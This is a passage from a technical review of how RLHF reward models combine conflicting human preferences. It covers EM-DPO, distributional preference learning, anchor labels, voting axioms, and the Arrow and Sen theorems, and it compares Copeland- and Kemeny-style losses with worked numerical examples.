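These figures show that a good fit to pooled data can hide bad predictions for everyone in it. They don't establish the broader claim, because a one-type model would miss the subgroups even if a two-type model could recover them. Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that a two-type model often could in principle. The paper's proposed disclosure standard is useful whether or not the broader claim holds. Researchers would report who the subgroups are, the model's estimates for each one, how much the data leave unidentified, and how far the conclusions depend on prior assumptions about the mixture.

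### Training a policy for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a training method, EM-DPO, that infers annotators' types and learns a policy for each type. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for data with hidden groups. The developer chooses the number of types, K, starts with one policy per type, and alternates between two steps.

The first step estimates which type each annotator belongs to. If η_k is the current share of type k and P_k(c) is the probability that type k's policy implies for a choice c, the probability that annotator i belongs to type k is

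γ_ik = η_k ∏ P_k(c) / Σ_l η_l ∏ P_l(c),

where the products run over her choices. The second step sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities. It then retrains each policy with DPO, counting annotator i's choices with weight γ_ik.

Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and each of an annotator's choices has probability 0.8 under the first type's policy and 0.4 under the second's. The probability that she belongs to the first type is 67% after one choice and 94% after four. The method therefore gets a lot of information from annotators who answer many questions and little from those who answer one.

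The researchers tested the value of a third option by simulating annotators, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice between phrases describing personality traits. The table gives the accuracy of the best available policy for each personality.

| Training | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
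| One DPO policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with true types and ample data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved results for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but they were still far below what was possible with the true types. Some of the improvement may come simply from the extra information in choosing one phrase out of three instead of one out of two. The researchers also scored each personality with whichever policy suited it best, so the test doesn't show that the method could match a new user to the right policy.

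In a second experiment, simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 questions with probabilities taken from opinion polls. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single policy for Britain and Pakistan but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. A developer who wants a single model would have to combine the policies, which raises a separate question of fairness between types.

### Learning a spread of rewards

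Distributional preference learning (DPL) is less ambitious. It estimates how widely opinions of each response vary, without sorting annotators into types. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as her identity, instructions or passing mood. An ordinary reward model reduces all of this to one score per response, and they prove that the resulting ranking is a Borda count. DPL instead gives each response a distribution of scores.

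In the simpler of two versions, the distribution for response y is normal, with mean r(y) and standard deviation s(y). The probability that y beats y' is then

Φ((r(y) − r(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. The other version, called categorical, divides the range of scores into evenly spaced values and learns a probability for each.

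DPL cannot estimate spread from a single pair of responses. If blunt and gentle comments each win half the time, equal means fit perfectly with any standard deviations. Estimating spread requires comparing results across many pairs. Suppose response B has a mean score of 0 and response C has a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, so C almost always beats B. A third response with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation would beat B 92% of the time and C 8% of the time. If its standard deviation were 2, it would beat B only 69% of the time, but it would beat C 31% of the time. A response that does surprisingly well against high-scoring responses and surprisingly badly against low-scoring ones probably has a wide spread.

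Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They pooled the halves without marking which was which, so the labeling instruction became a hidden context that they could check. They measured its effect with r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the pooled data. For the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53, and 0.41.

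They then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe response higher 52% of the time after training on helpfulness alone, 4% after training on harmlessness alone, and 25% after training on both.

DPL's average scores gave no improvement, with rates of 31% and 32%. Ranking responses by the first percentile of their score distributions lowered the rates to 20% for the normal version and 13% for the categorical one. This ranking penalizes a response that scores badly under either instruction. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% for both versions, against 68% for the ordinary model. The test measures how the reward models rank given responses, not how a chatbot trained with those models behaves.

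The experiment shows that DPL can detect conflicting labels, but not why they conflict. A response also gets a wide spread if annotators find it hard to judge and answer carelessly. Siththaranjan and colleagues count such errors as hidden context too, so a wide spread may call for personalization or only for more careful annotators. The learned mean also may not equal the population's average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from these comparisons, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) traces DPO's failure to maximize average reward to the same limitation.

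### Fixing the scale with anchors

The normal-distribution version of DPL also has its own identifiability problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons determine neither the level of the means nor the common scale of the means and standard deviations. As with ordinary rewards, shifting every mean by the same amount changes no win rate. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation also leaves every win rate unchanged, because it doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction.

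The jailbreak result still holds. The first percentile of a normal distribution is r − 2.33s, and neither change alters the order of two responses on that measure. The r² figures are less secure. They would also hold if the same shift and scale applied to every prompt, but each prompt can have its own shift, as with ordinary rewards, and here its own scale too. If r² covers responses to many prompts, its value depends partly on the shift and scale the network happens to give each one. For the same reason, a developer can't use comparisons alone to justify flagging every response whose standard deviation exceeds 1.

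HH-RLHF makes the problem worse because it has only two responses per conversation. Even after fixing the level and scale, each conversation has two unknowns and only one win rate to estimate them from. The estimates of spread must therefore come from the network's tendency to give similar responses similar estimates.

Fang and colleagues propose adding two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, called anchors, which record whether a response clears a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. In the normal model, a response clears threshold t with probability Φ((r − t)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two pass rates, then

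s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it cleared the low one only 69% of the time, z₁ would be 0.5, and the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

In experiments on four datasets with several annotations per pair, the anchors usually improved the reward models. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the normal model without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Responses selected by ranking on a low percentile also scored higher on a separate reward model, which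 supports Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious rule.

Existing datasets rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them for these experiments instead of collecting them from annotators. They scored each response with another reward model or a language-model judge and applied two cutoffs to the scores. The other methods didn't receive these labels, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge rather than from fixing the scale.

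The anchors also don't fit the theorem, which assumes that they reflect the same varying opinions as the comparisons. One judge's score for a response contains no information about how far people differ over it, so the resulting spread may mostly reflect how hard that judge's scores are to predict.

Anchors from many annotators would avoid this mismatch, but they would still measure only the total spread. An 84% pass rate could mean that 84% of people always approve of the response, or that everyone approves of it 84% of the time. To separate the two, the developer would again have to ask the same people more than once.

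## How does a single reward model combine conflicting preferences?

Training a single reward model requires combining annotators' preferences into one ranking, even if the developer knows exactly how they disagree. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons does this without anyone choosing a voting rule. Under the idealized conditions of the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, meaning by their average pairwise win rate.

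### Why the fit produces a Borda count

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which a beats b. As r(a) changes, the loss changes in proportion to

Σ_{b≠a} [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)].

At the minimum this sum is zero, so each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins.

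To get a ranking from this, imagine that each response also ties with itself, which adds σ(0) = ½ to its total. Every response then faces the same set of rivals, and a response with reward t has a predicted total of

S(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)),

where the sum now runs over all the responses. S is the same function for every response and always rises with t. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it wins more comparisons. If some response never loses, no finite score is high enough for it, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards. The penalty contributes another increasing term to S and leaves the ranking unchanged.

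*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five annotators and three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each annotator compares every pair once, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted rewards are about 0 for red, −0.31 for blue and −1.55 for green.

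| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first color | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two percentages add up to 140% in both columns, as the proof requires, but every prediction is wrong by about 18 points. The model predicts that red usually beats blue, when most annotators choose blue. Because the total is fixed, the model overestimates red against blue by as much as it underestimates red's unanimous win over green.

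With equal reference probabilities and λ = 1, the trained policy would answer red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At λ = 0.1 it would answer red 95% of the time, although three of the five annotators like blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the effect with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons in these proportions and no KL penalty. The RLHF policy answered red almost every time. When they repeated the experiment with only red and blue, the policy answered blue.

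### Four voting criteria

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It uses criteria called axioms to evaluate voting rules, and four of these axioms matter most in the debate over RLHF. The last column assumes that each annotator has a complete ranking and that all pairs appear equally often.

| Criterion | What it requires | Borda count |
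|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If every annotator prefers one response to another, it ranks higher | Meets it |
| Majority consistency | A response that more than half of annotators like best ranks first | Can fail |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner, which a majority prefers to each other response, ranks first | Can fail |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority preferences form a ranking, the result matches that ranking | Can fail |

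To see why Borda meets the first criterion, suppose everyone prefers A to B. Anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A wins at least as often as B against every other response. A also wins every comparison with B, so A's total is higher.

In the color example, the fitted rewards violate the other three criteria at once. More than half of the annotators like blue best, so blue is also the Condorcet winner. The majority preferences rank the colors blue, red, green, but the fitted rewards rank them red, blue, green. A Condorcet winner needn't be the favorite of a majority, because a compromise that few people rank first can still beat each rival in a pairwise vote.

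### Unequal comparison counts

Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often. Each response's predicted wins still equal its observed wins, but responses are no longer compared with the same mix of alternatives, so their win totals aren't comparable. In the color example, with everyone's preferences unchanged, red and blue tie if their pair appears exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs. If it appears three times as often, the model predicts that blue beats red 53% of the time.

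How developers generate responses affects this mix. If they draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference model, the proof still holds, with each competing response weighted by its reference probability. The reward then ranks responses by their average win rate against the reference model's output. Suppose the reference model answers red and blue equally often. Red ranks first only if more than 20% of the model's answers are green, a color that every annotator likes less than red.

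*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, proves that the fit has two properties even when the counts vary. It is monotonic, meaning that if another annotator picks A over B, A's reward never falls relative to any other response, and B's never rises. It also satisfies a form of Pareto optimality. If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and A has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, the fit won't rank A below B.

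But the fit fails pairwise majority consistency, and it also fails separability, which requires that if A ranks above B in two datasets, it still does when they are combined. Suppose A and B are never compared with each other, only with a third response, C:

| Data | A's wins against C | B's wins against C | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | A |
| Second batch | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | A |
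| Combined | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) | B |

The second group of annotators likes C much more than the first group does, and most of A's comparisons come from the second group. This reversal can't happen if each group compares all pairs equally often, because the groups' Borda totals then add together.

### Reward models with limited features

Reward models calculate scores from features instead of scoring each response independently, which lets them score new responses but restricts the rankings they can produce. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward multiplies the feature by a weight, so it can rank the responses in ascending or descending order of the feature, but it can't produce the other four rankings.

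Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a linear reward learned from preferences can violate even Pareto optimality. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses, even when every annotator ranks every response and each annotator's ranking could come from a linear reward.

The following example adapts their proof and corrects an error in one parameter value, which Nasipuri and colleagues also noticed. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, both measured relative to response C. Three of five annotators value the two features equally. The other two dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Each annotator always picks the response that gives them higher utility.

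| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility for three annotators | Utility for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All five annotators prefer C′ to C. But if all pairs appear equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, so C′ scores about 0.002 lower than C.

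This happens because the same 60% majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The best fit spaces the three responses almost evenly, and the detail values of 2, 1 and 0 produce that spacing on their own. Warmth therefore gets almost no weight, although it is the reason three annotators prefer C′. The unanimous comparison moves the weights in the right direction, but it is only one of 15 pairs.

The mistake here is tiny, as is the unanimous preference for C′ over C that it overrides. If the small differences in the table were ten times larger, the fit would rank C′ correctly. But the violation can be larger when the unanimous pair makes up a smaller share of the data. With enough near-copies of A, B and C, the weights would stay close to 0.27 and 0 even if everyone preferred C′ to C by a full unit.

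The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, but training also changes the features it receives, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But a more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on their parameters. The paper also shows that a linear reward restores Pareto optimality in an idealized setting where the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. In the example above, this would require the data to include comparisons between responses that differ in warmth but not in detail.

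Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule. Fitting the reward to the majority's choice on each pair restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes violates Pareto optimality. Their solution builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency if a linear reward could produce each annotator's ranking.

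A rule that meets more criteria doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates Ge and colleagues' construction with up to 2,000 comparisons per pair. Their rule ranked responses consistently with the unanimous preference in all thirty runs at every sample size. But with enough data, both their rule and the Bradley-Terry fit ranked response A from the example above first, which gave the less satisfied group a utility of −2.

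### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

No voting rule has every desirable property. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to RLHF and concludes that it can't align a model with everyone's values through a democratic process.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

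- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- It is Pareto optimal.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- It has no dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Mishra's statement of the theorem leaves out the first condition, but the theorem is false without it.

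Borda violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the color example, blue ranks above red when those are the only options, but adding green reverses their order even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that some researchers say RLHF satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because they use the name for a different property, in which the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same when a third becomes available. The Bradley-Terry model assumes something similar about choices, but the group ranking it produces can still violate Arrow's condition.

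Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out treating all annotators equally, though Mishra takes it to mean that no unique voting rule can train a model while doing so. Borda gives every annotator's comparisons the same weight, so exchanging two people's answers would change nothing. The theorem does show that someone has to decide which of its conditions to give up, and that decision can affect the result.

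Suppose 30% of annotators rank A, B, C in that order, 45% rank B, C, A, and 25% rank C, A, B. If only first choices count, B wins. If C, which has the fewest first choices, is eliminated and the other two go to a runoff, A wins by 55% to 45%. Because the choice of rule can change the winner, Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule makes sense whether or not the broader conclusion follows.

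Amartya Sen's theorem shows that individual rights can conflict with Pareto optimality. If at least two people each have the right to decide between a pair of options that differ only in that person's private affairs, no rule can respect those rights and satisfy Pareto optimality for every combination of preferences. The rankings in Mishra's illustration don't produce this conflict, but other rankings do.

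Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant, which could swear with nobody, only with Ana, or only with Ben. Ana would most like it to swear with nobody, but she would rather it swear with her than with Ben, because she thinks swearing is bad for him. Ben would most like it to swear only with Ana, because he thinks she is too prim. His second choice is for it to swear only with him, and his last is for it to swear with nobody. If Ana controls her own conversations, swearing with nobody beats swearing only with Ana. If Ben controls his, swearing only with Ben beats swearing with nobody. But both prefer that it swear only with Ana rather than only with Ben, so every option loses to another.

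Mishra concludes that developers should build models for particular groups rather than for everyone. But the conflict in this example comes from Ana's and Ben's preferences about each other's conversations. An assistant that followed each user's own setting would swear only with Ben. This would respect both people's rights but not their shared preference for another outcome, and many people would accept that. Ordinary RLHF data don't record preferences about other people's conversations, because annotators only compare responses to a prompt.

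### How RLHF differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that results about elections need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the theory usually assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible responses are practically unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared.

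A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference when different annotators compare different pairs. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but half the annotators rank C above both and the other half rank it below both. If only the first half compare A with C, and only the second half compare B with C, then A always loses to C and B always beats it. Without direct comparisons of A and B, the fitted model ranks B above A. Borda's guarantee of Pareto optimality doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every annotator compares every pair.

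Other differences make some criteria less important. Dai and Fleisig argue that majority consistency has no clear counterpart in RLHF because the goal is to score responses, not to choose one winner. This is a good reason not to judge a reward model only by the response it scores highest. But when λ is small, the policy in effect chooses a winner for each prompt, as the color experiment showed.

They also suggest ignoring very small preferences. Their version of Pareto optimality applies only when everyone, including people who weren't annotators, prefers one response by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.02, the mistake about C and C′ in the earlier table wouldn't count as a violation. Their version of Condorcet consistency changes the criterion more, because it compares average utilities instead of counting majorities. If three people slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer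 B, the average may favor B even though the majority favors A.

### Worst cases and actual data

By Arrow's theorem, every rule fails for at least one combination of preferences, but such combinations may be rare. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees of this kind usually concern the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. They can therefore rule out methods that would work well on realistic data.

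For example, suppose the options are a short, a medium and a long answer. Each annotator has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when voters have preferences of this kind and their number is odd, majority preferences never form a cycle. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions, so his theorem does not rule it out.

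The color example has this structure if blue stands for short, red for medium and green for long. Three annotators prefer short, then medium, then long, while two prefer medium, then long, then short. Majority voting selects the short answer, but Borda selects the medium one. So this disagreement with the majority isn't a consequence of Arrow's theorem, because majority voting was available and would have avoided it.

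Measuring how often real reward models violate these criteria requires several annotators' judgments of the same responses, which most RLHF datasets don't provide. Nasipuri and colleagues used Machine Deliberation, a dataset that does. They fitted a linear reward designed to respect unanimous and majority preferences, and it had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry reward. The Bradley-Terry reward therefore violates these criteria on real data, but a result for linear rewards on one dataset is weak evidence of how often a large language model's reward does.

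### What Borda does well

A developer who has to give everyone the same model may reasonably prefer the medium answer as a compromise. No annotator ranks it last, while two of the five rank the short answer last. It also has a better average rank, 1.6 compared with 1.8 for the short answer. Under majority consistency, a bare majority gets its favorite even when a minority likes that option least.

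Borda's disagreement with the majority is also limited. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons against every rival, so its average win rate is above 50%. The average across all responses is exactly 50%, so a Condorcet winner can't rank last. By the same reasoning, a response that loses to every other response by majority can't rank first.

When annotators share one utility function, the Borda ranking that a Bradley-Terry model produces is correct even if the model's logistic assumption is wrong. Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability F(u(A) − u(B)), where u is their utility and F is any increasing function. A response with higher utility is then more likely to beat each possible rival, so Borda ranks the responses correctly, although the fitted gaps between rewards may be wrong. This guarantee no longer holds when the noise varies from pair to pair, as in Xing's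 example of annotators who overlook subtle differences.

Borda is also easy to use with RLHF data. It needs only the pooled win rate for each pair, so annotators don't have to rank every response or identify themselves. But the result depends on which responses the developer includes. If the developer adds a second short answer that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the first gains five wins and the medium answer gains only two, so the first short answer overtakes the medium one by 11 wins to 9.

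## Why does RLHF work if it breaks voting axioms?

A single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank a Condorcet winner below a response that most annotators like less. Yet RLHF has produced models that people prefer to earlier ones. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because developers usually pay only one annotator to compare each pair of responses, and with one label per pair, the Borda count and majority voting give compatible results.

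### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair of responses to a prompt has a label from exactly one annotator, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted reward is Condorcet consistent, meaning that a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. They also prove that it is pairwise majority consistent, meaning that if the labels form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

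The proof starts from the result that the fitted reward orders responses by their total win rate. When every win rate is 0 or 1, that total is the number of rivals a response beats, which is its score under the Copeland rule. Among n responses, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins. Each of the others has lost at least once, so it has at most n − 2 wins. If the labels form a ranking, the win counts follow that ranking, from n − 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom.

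Xiao and colleagues also show that Pareto optimality and majority consistency still fail. If three labels form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), each response has one win and all three get the same reward, even though the only annotator who compared A with B chose A. This is a weak objection to RLHF, because no ranking could be consistent with all three labels. Majority consistency has no clear meaning here, because an annotator with cyclic preferences may have no favorite.

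Pareto optimality can fail more seriously if we consider what the annotators would have said about the pairs they didn't see. Suppose half of them rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them C, D, A, B, so everyone prefers A to B. If each pair goes to one random annotator, annotators from the second half may happen to compare A with C and D, while annotators from the first half compare B with C and D. B then has two wins and A has only its win against B, so B gets the higher reward. This happens one time in 16, and A and B tie a quarter of the time. A Borda count over all the annotators would always rank A above B.

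### From labels to the population

The theorem guarantees that the reward respects the labels, but the labels may not reflect what most annotators think. In the color example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five annotators like blue best, but the Borda count ranks red first. Suppose the developer draws a new annotator at random for each pair. Red always beats green and beats blue with probability 0.4, so red is the Condorcet winner in the labels with probability 0.4. Blue beats both red and green with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so red is still the most likely winner. There is no winner in the remaining 0.24 of cases, because blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue.

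The problem gets worse with more responses, because a Condorcet winner has to win more comparisons. If every pair had the 72.6% agreement rate of InstructGPT's annotators, a randomly drawn annotator would pick the more popular response 84% of the time. If an annotator were drawn independently for each comparison, the population's Condorcet winner would win all its comparisons 58% of the time among four responses and 24% among nine.

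If one annotator labels all three pairs of colors, no cycle can occur and blue comes first 60% of the time. But then the reward reproduces one person's ranking instead of combining several people's preferences. OpenAI's procedure for training InstructGPT was closer to this case. Its annotators ranked the responses, and pairs taken from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, although Xiao and colleagues cite the procedure as a setting where cycles could arise.

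### Pooling across prompts

A reward model has to score responses to prompts no annotator has seen, so it combines what it learns from similar prompts. This can undo the effect of having only one label per pair.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 differently worded requests for a color, each with one randomly drawn annotator per pair. A network that memorized each prompt separately would rank red first on about 400 of them and blue first on about 360, with a three-way tie on the rest. A network that treated all 1,000 as the same request would in effect pool their comparisons, in which red beats blue 40% of the time, red beats green every time and blue beats green 60% of the time. These are the win rates of the original five annotators, so the network would rank red first, as the Borda count does.

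Real reward models probably fall between these extremes, but developers try to avoid memorization. Siththaranjan and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiment also suggests that pooling happens in practice, because their reward model blended the helpfulness and harmlessness labels even though each pair had only one of the two.

Pooling would help in the example with four responses. Random differences in who labeled which pair would average out, restoring the unanimous preference for A over B.

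### How many annotators label each pair?

The single-annotator assumption fits most of InstructGPT's comparisons and, according to Whitfill and Slocum, the typical preference dataset. Many public datasets also have only two responses per prompt. The theorem implies only that the response the annotator chose gets the higher reward in these datasets.

But the assumption isn't universal. MultiPref and the other datasets that Fang and colleagues used have several annotations per pair. Xiao and colleagues themselves cite the papers that introduced two public datasets, HelpSteer and OpenAssistant, when they mention training on labels aggregated from several people.

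They also call RLHF's consistency "largely incidental", because it depends on developers being unable to afford a second label for the same pair of responses. AI feedback weakens that constraint. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle in a written constitution as a voter, and note that a language model can cheaply judge each pair against several principles. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward to all these judgments, the win rates can again take any value between 0 and 1, and the theorem no longer applies.

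### Rewards that grow without limit

The published proof also has a gap. It works for some cyclic labels, but not in the cases that matter most, when the labels contain a Condorcet winner or form a ranking. The proof sets the slope of the loss to zero, which is possible only if the loss has a minimum at some finite set of rewards. If a response wins every comparison, no such minimum exists, because the Bradley-Terry model never predicts a win with certainty. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) states the same fact for a single pair with a win rate of 0 or 1.

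The conclusion still holds with a small change. If the labels form a ranking, every pair that the reward orders wrongly adds at least log 2 (about 0.693) to the total loss. The loss can get as close to zero as we like, and any rewards that bring it below log 2 must rank every pair correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues' small penalty on large rewards makes the conclusion hold for any set of labels.

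The sizes of the rewards are less reliable than their order. Suppose one annotator picks A over B, and the developer adds a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the training loss. The fitted gap between the two rewards is 2.13 with c = 0.1 and 5.83 with c = 0.001. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and the KL weight λ is 1, the trained policy produces A 89% of the time in the first case and 99.7% in the second, even though the two responses may have been almost equal. So a reward model that memorizes single labels can agree with the majority label on every pair and still produce a badly overconfident policy.

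### Copeland RLHF

When a developer does have several labels for each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with one label that records the majority's choice. The loss becomes

L(r) = −Σ 1[p(y, y') > ½] log σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where p(y, y') is the share of annotators who choose y over y', the bracket equals 1 if that share is more than half and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every ordered pair. They call this Copeland RLHF, because the fitted reward follows the Copeland rule.

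In the color example, a majority prefers blue to red, blue to green, and red to green. Blue has two wins, red one and green none, so Copeland RLHF ranks blue first. If every annotator has a complete ranking and no pair ties, the method satisfies all four voting criteria introduced earlier. It also needs a penalty on large rewards whenever some response beats all the others, for the same reason as before.

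These guarantees assume a reward model that can give each response any score. Ge and colleagues showed that with linear rewards, minimizing the same loss can still produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.

The guarantees also concern the majority among the people who supplied labels. With only a few labels per pair, that majority often differs from the population's. The table shows the color example when the developer draws annotators independently from a large population with the same mix of preferences. The last column assumes that the reward model then pools the majority labels from many similar prompts.

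| Labels per pair | Blue wins both comparisons | Red wins both comparisons | Cycle | Ranked first after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% | Red |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% | Red |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% | Blue |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% | Blue |

With three labels per comparison, blue is the most likely winner on any one prompt, but pooling still puts red first. Blue comes first after pooling only if the majority label matches the population's majority more than two thirds of the time on blue's comparisons. The match rate is 65% with three labels and 68% with five.

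Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many more annotators and much more data. It also discards information by treating a 60% majority the same as a unanimous choice. A policy trained on the result could not learn that two of the five annotators like blue least.

### Losses based on other voting rules

An and colleagues try to get similar results without collecting repeated labels. Their loss functions use each annotator's choice directly, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, but change how much a large reward gap matters. If Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, their Soft Copeland loss is

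L(Δ) = −tanh(k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (c/2)Δ².

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides, so once the chosen response is well ahead of the rejected one, widening the gap barely lowers the loss. The settings k and τ control how sharply the curve bends, and the last term keeps the gap finite.

They prove that for a single pair, the best gap favors the response that the majority chose. Their other main result about this loss is that, as the curve becomes sharper, a response's average score approaches its wins minus its losses. But the learned reward determines those wins and losses, so the result holds for any reward and doesn't show that training finds the Copeland ranking.

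On average, a pair contributes to the loss in proportion to its majority margin, so a unanimous pair has five times the influence of one that splits 60–40. When there are several responses, a sharp curve and a small penalty bring the best fit close to a different voting rule, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In the color example, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 choices, while red, blue, green contradicts 5. The Kemeny rule is also Condorcet consistent, so this limit still ranks a Condorcet winner first.

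With a large penalty, however, the gaps stay small, where the curve is almost straight, so the fit returns to the Borda order. If k = 4 and τ = 1, the best fit to the color example ranks blue first when c = 0.1 but red first when c = 1. A developer using this loss would have to check which voting rule their settings produced.

An and colleagues also propose a Soft Kemeny loss, σ(−Δ/τ), which is explicitly designed to approximate the Kemeny rule. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 1 for each choice the reward contradicts and 0 for each choice it matches, so the total approaches the number of contradictions. This loss has an advantage over Copeland RLHF when each pair has only one label, because Copeland RLHF then reduces to ordinary RLHF, and pooling across prompts puts red first. The Soft Kemeny loss would put blue first if the reward model shared scores across the prompts and training found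 the best fit.

The Soft Kemeny loss may be difficult to minimize. It is nearly flat for the pairs that the reward model gets most wrong, so training may leave a confident mistake in place. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, has its largest gradients on those pairs.

### Reweighting the comparisons

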